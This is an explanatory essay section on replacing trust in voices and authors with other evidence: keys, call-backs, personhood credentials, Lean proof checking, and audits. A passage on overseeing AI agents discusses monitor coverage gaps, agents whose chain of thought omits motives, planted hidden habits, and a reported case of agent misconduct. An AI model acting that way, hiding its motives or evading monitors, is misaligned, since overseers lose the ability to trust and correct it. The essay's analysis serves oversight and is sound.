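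| Signed provenance | A particular key signed the file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the scene was staged | A stolen key, or software that strips the record |
| Personhood credential | An issuer once gave this credential to a real person | Which person, and who or what wrote the message | Lending, selling or mistakes by the issuer |

A cryptographic key is the strongest replacement for a familiar voice. NIST calls some keys phishing-resistant, meaning a fake website can't collect anything reusable even if the user notices nothing wrong. WebAuthn, for example, uses a different key for each website name, so a reply given to a fake site is useless at the real one. A code the user types lacks this protection because the fake site can pass it on to the real one.

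NIST also describes authentication intent, which requires the user to respond to each request, for example by pressing a button. This makes it harder for malware to use a key without its owner's knowledge. But a button press shows only that someone meant to answer a request. The officer who approves payments needs to know that the director meant to send this amount to this account. A better system would display the amount and account on the key's own screen and include them in what the key signs. Even then, the director might have believed a lie about why the payment was due.

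A call-back is only as reliable as the number dialed, so the officer should take the number from company records and never from the message under suspicion. NIST treats a change to a registered telephone number as adding a new authenticator, which needs its own checks, and a company could treat changes to its directory the same way. Otherwise a fraudster could have the director's entry changed a week before asking for money. During the call, the evidence is that the person who answers controls the director's line, so the officer doesn't have to judge the voice.

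Two-person approval adds protection only if the second person looks at different evidence. Suppose each approver, making separate enquiries, would catch 80% of frauds. Only 4% would then get past both, compared with 20% if the second approver just trusted the first.

Signed provenance is useful mainly when it is present. Suppose 20% of genuine videos and 0.1% of fakes carry a valid signature from a known camera. A signature then has a likelihood ratio of 200 in favour of the video being genuine, while a missing signature has a ratio of 0.8 (80% divided by 99.9%) and barely changes the odds. An institution that rejected every unsigned video would reject four-fifths of the genuine ones. A signature also can't show that the events in front of the camera were what they seemed.

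### Personhood credentials

In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to tell people from AI systems online without asking for names. They argue that AI systems can't pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography, and their proposal relies on both limits. An issuer, such as a government office, checks the applicant in person or inspects a physical document, then grants at most one credential. The holder's device can later give a website a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the holder has a valid credential and reveals nothing else.

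The website sees a pseudonym specific to that site. One credential can't open two accounts there, so a person the site bans can't simply sign up again. Other sites see different pseudonyms, and the design prevents anyone from linking them, even if the sites and the issuer share their records.

Credentials help mainly by limiting the scale of abuse. If a site allows each credential 20 messages a day, a spammer who has rented 50 credentials can send 1,000 messages a day rather than millions. A credential doesn't show that its holder wrote the messages, since the holder may have used an AI agent. Requiring credentials would also have done little to prevent the fraud at Fideuram, which real people could have carried out with their own credentials.

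Adler and colleagues say that equal access, free expression, the power of issuers and websites, and resistance to attack and error all need care. People without documents, or who can't travel to an office, may be unable to get a credential. If many services required one, an issuer could shut someone out of much of the internet by refusing to give them one. Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so people can choose one they trust. But if each of five issuers allows one credential per person, someone could collect five, making the limit on scale five times looser.

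Privacy is an argument both for and against anonymous credentials. People may speak less freely if they doubt that their pseudonyms are unlinkable, and few can check the cryptography. Adler and colleagues reply that without such credentials, institutions may demand legal names. They cite a Chinese proposal for a national system that would tie online activity to legal identity. Anonymous credentials suit a public forum, where it matters only that each account belongs to a different person. They are not enough for an officer checking a payment instruction, who has to know which person gave it.

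### Account recovery

People lose phones and forget passwords, so every login system needs a way to restore access, and an attacker can use it instead of the normal login. Suppose a company requires a hardware key to log in, but its help desk will replace a lost key after a telephone call, and 60% of cloned voices get through that call. The company is then relying on voices again, because the attacker will phone the help desk.

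NIST advises services to encourage users to keep at least two separate means of authentication, so that they rarely need account recovery. A director could register two hardware keys and keep one in a safe. NIST forbids email as a second channel for logging in, but doesn't forbid it for recovery codes. If an emailed code is enough to reset an account, anyone who gets into the owner's mailbox can take over the account without the hardware key.

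Keys that synchronise through a cloud service are easier to replace, but an attacker can also target the cloud account. For its highest level of assurance, NIST requires keys that can't leave their hardware. Stricter recovery rules also exclude people. If staff must collect a new key in person, it's a small inconvenience for those at head office, but a remote employee may lose several days of work.

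### Effort and understanding

When tailored letters stopped being informative, employers turned to workers' reputations. A track record shows how someone's earlier work turned out, provided that somebody checked it, but not how much care went into the latest report. Short records are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a reviewer with 50 past reviews and no known mistakes could still be missing a serious fault in up to about 6% of cases. If the reviewer has since started drafting with AI, the old record reflects a different way of working.

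Live questioning tests understanding more directly, and people can't rehearse it as they can a recorded talk, such as the STOC videos. The best questions have answers that aren't in the document. For example, the officer could ask what the company would lose if the supplier missed its first deadline. A pass shows that the person in the room can reason about the deal, as long as nobody is prompting them, but not that they wrote the memo. Live questioning can also penalise people who are nervous or working in a second language.

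Questioning authors about every report would take too long, but an institution can choose reports at random. If each report has a 10% chance of leading to an interview, someone who writes 20 a year has an 88% chance of at least one interview, which gives them a reason to understand all 20.

### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof provides evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing its author sounds or how famous they are. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes a theorem and every step of its proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules.

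Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the one the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about interpreting such checks, gives an example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, two positive cubes never add up to a third, and likewise for higher powers. A careless Lean version that applies to all natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any attempt to prove that version. A version that was accidentally too easy would be more dangerous, because a valid proof of it would pass.

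Readers can also mistake a check of one result for a check of another. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who assumed that the kernel had checked the main theorem whenever a paper came with Lean code would be wrong in about one case in eight.

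Some formal statements are themselves very long. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The meaning of the theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest set of these definitions.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the pattern of prime numbers, avoided this problem. Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had confirmed four things:

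- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it.

A statement that experts vetted independently of the proof is better evidence than one supplied with the proof, because the prover could not adjust it. The communities were fully confident that the proof was correct but still looked forward to work explaining its ideas. A machine check can therefore replace trust in an author's argument, but it gives no evidence that anyone, including the author, understands the argument.

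Lean couldn't check anything in most incident reports, but it could check some rules for AI agents. A company could prove that its payment software never releases more than $100,000 without two approvals. If the formal rule doesn't require the approvals to come from different people, one person could approve twice and the proof would still be valid.

### What an AI system is doing

Developers can try to keep chains of thought informative, for example by training models to write monitorable ones. An overseer also needs evidence that doesn't depend on that text.

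Monitoring an agent's actions shows what it did, but often not why. A payment to a supplier's supposed new bank account looks the same whether the supplier has changed banks or the payment is a theft. The officer reviewing the payment can check by calling the supplier, which is usually more reliable than any explanation of the agent's motives.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Action-only monitoring improved somewhat with GPT-6 Astra, as described earlier, but this result applies only to activity the monitor covers. Davies and Bearman note that outsiders probing developers' systems have found gaps in coverage, and OpenAI's monitor wasn't running during the Hugging Face incident. They ask developers to disclose any important way the monitor they use differs from the one they tested. A buyer should ask what share of an agent's actions the monitor covers, because a monitor that catches 90% of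 the misconduct in what it covers, but covers only half of the traffic, catches 45% overall.

Interpretability research studies a model's internal computation, so it could in principle work even if the model wrote nothing. It isn't yet a full replacement. In October 2026, Davies and Bearman still described methods that match the insight from a chain of thought as a future possibility. Finding an internal pattern that correlates with deception also doesn't show that the model is deceiving anyone in a particular case, or that no other pattern serves the same function.

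An overseer can judge an interpretability method by its results on models whose faults are known. Suppose testers give ten models a hidden habit, leave ten others alone, and ask a team to sort them without being told which is which. If the team finds the habit in eight of the first ten and wrongly reports it in one of the others, a finding has a likelihood ratio of 8. This result would still be weak evidence of how well the method finds habits that arise by accident, which may look different inside the model.

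Outside audits reduce the need to take a developer's word. Davies and Bearman report that in a pilot assessment in early 2026, developers gave the evaluation group METR access to internal models and their raw chains of thought under agreed terms. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access where an assessment needs it. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share details of a model's design when they are highly relevant to risk, but warned that the details could leak.

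With raw access, auditors can repeat a developer's tests instead of relying on its summary. They may still need help to understand the model's reasoning. When OpenAI published reasoning from a recent case of agent misconduct, it added plain-language interpretations beside the original. An auditor who can't follow the original has to trust the developer's interpretation. An audit also covers only the model and period the auditors examined, so a later version needs another audit.

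### When one weakness defeats several checks

Common-cause failure occurs when one capability defeats several checks at once. Suppose a company uses three checks, and each lets through 10% of fakes. If the checks fail independently, 0.1% of fakes (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases one tool defeats all three. Each check still passes 10% of fakes overall, so in the other 95% of cases it must pass about 5.3%. The share that gets through everything is:

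0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%

That is 50 times as many as before. The remedy depends on what the company adds.

| Checks | Fakes that pass all of them |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.10% |
| Three checks that share a weakness | 5.01% |
| The same three and a fourth with that weakness | 5.00% |
| The same three and an unrelated check that passes 10% | 0.50% |

A fourth check that shares the weakness of the first three stops almost no extra fakes but still delays honest people. If each check independently passes 98% of genuine cases, three checks delay about 6% of those cases and four delay about 8%.

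Testing the checks one at a time can't reveal the shared weakness, because in a trial with 200 fakes, about 20 would pass each check either way. The company has to put the same fakes through all three checks. It should expect about ten to pass all three if the checks share the weakness, but none or perhaps one if they are independent.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepted it, and so did nanoda, a checker that another programmer had written separately in a different language. As de Moura explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the two programs had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both by using an expression that the kernel never inspected and that nanoda wrongly accepted. The nanoda bug had already been fixed, but the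 proof was checked with a week-old version. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its programmers had copied that part of the design.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, Lean's creator, de Moura, reported that a search using one of OpenAI's models had found several more mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Independent checking evidently helps, though less than multiplying the checkers' failure rates would suggest.

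AI has also changed how likely such failures are. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that using several checkers worked well for years because people found few serious bugs, until AI models became very good at finding them. Breitner responded by building a checker, con-leche, with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a contradiction. The software that runs con-leche could still have a fault, so a second version, con-ron, runs on different software. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) considers it very unlikely that both would have the same fault.

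Other institutions can also ask what their checks have in common. A voice call, a video call and a memo in a familiar style can all come from the same kind of AI system. One stolen phone may defeat both a call-back and a signing key, even though the two look unrelated. Fideuram's two senior employees had both heard the same story. If a model never wrote down a motive in its chain of thought, an AI monitor and an auditor who read the chain of thought will miss it, and so will an officer who reads a summary.

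### How a substitute decays

A substitute signal can stop working while still looking the same, particularly when people see only a label. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) studied a first-year economics course at a UK university that gave students AI-generated podcasts, answers to common questions and study guides. A teaching assistant the students knew checked everything before the university released it with the label "AI-generated and academically verified".

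The materials covered one half of the course. Students scored 2.34 marks out of 50 higher on that half than expected from the other half and the previous year, mostly because the weakest students did better. That average depends heavily on a few students, and the study can't separate the effect of checking from that of having extra materials. Its evidence about the label comes from notes on interviews and feedback from 36 students. One said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA [teaching assistant]." Some said the label had prompted them to ask deeper questions rather than stop asking.

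Most of the work was checking. Each weekly set took about 30 minutes to produce and verify, or 2.5 hours over five weeks. Dang and Nguyen warn that a label can stay in use after the checking behind it has become cursory, for example if the amount of material grows faster than the time available to check it, or if an update to the AI model changes the kind of errors it makes. They didn't observe this, but it is plausible, since producing 50 sets in the same 2.5 hours would leave three minutes for each.

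Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts contain a serious error. A careful checker finds and corrects 9 of them, so 1 labelled set in 100 is wrong. A hurried checker finds and corrects 2, so 8 in 100 are wrong. The label is the same in both cases, and students who have learned to trust it may check less for themselves.

Dang and Nguyen propose recording what was checked, who checked it and when. If software did the checking, the record should include its version, since "checked by nanoda" meant little for the false Collatz proof without the date of the copy used. NIST similarly requires services to log when a user adds, renews or changes an authenticator. For two-person approval, a company could record how long the second person spent and what evidence they consulted.

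A record can also become a formality, so the institution should sometimes plant a known error in the material and see whether the checker finds it. If checkers find too few of these errors, the institution can retire the label. The replacement rule should state from the start how much time thorough checks need, because a company that plans for 30 minutes of checking and later allows three is no longer using the substitute it approved.
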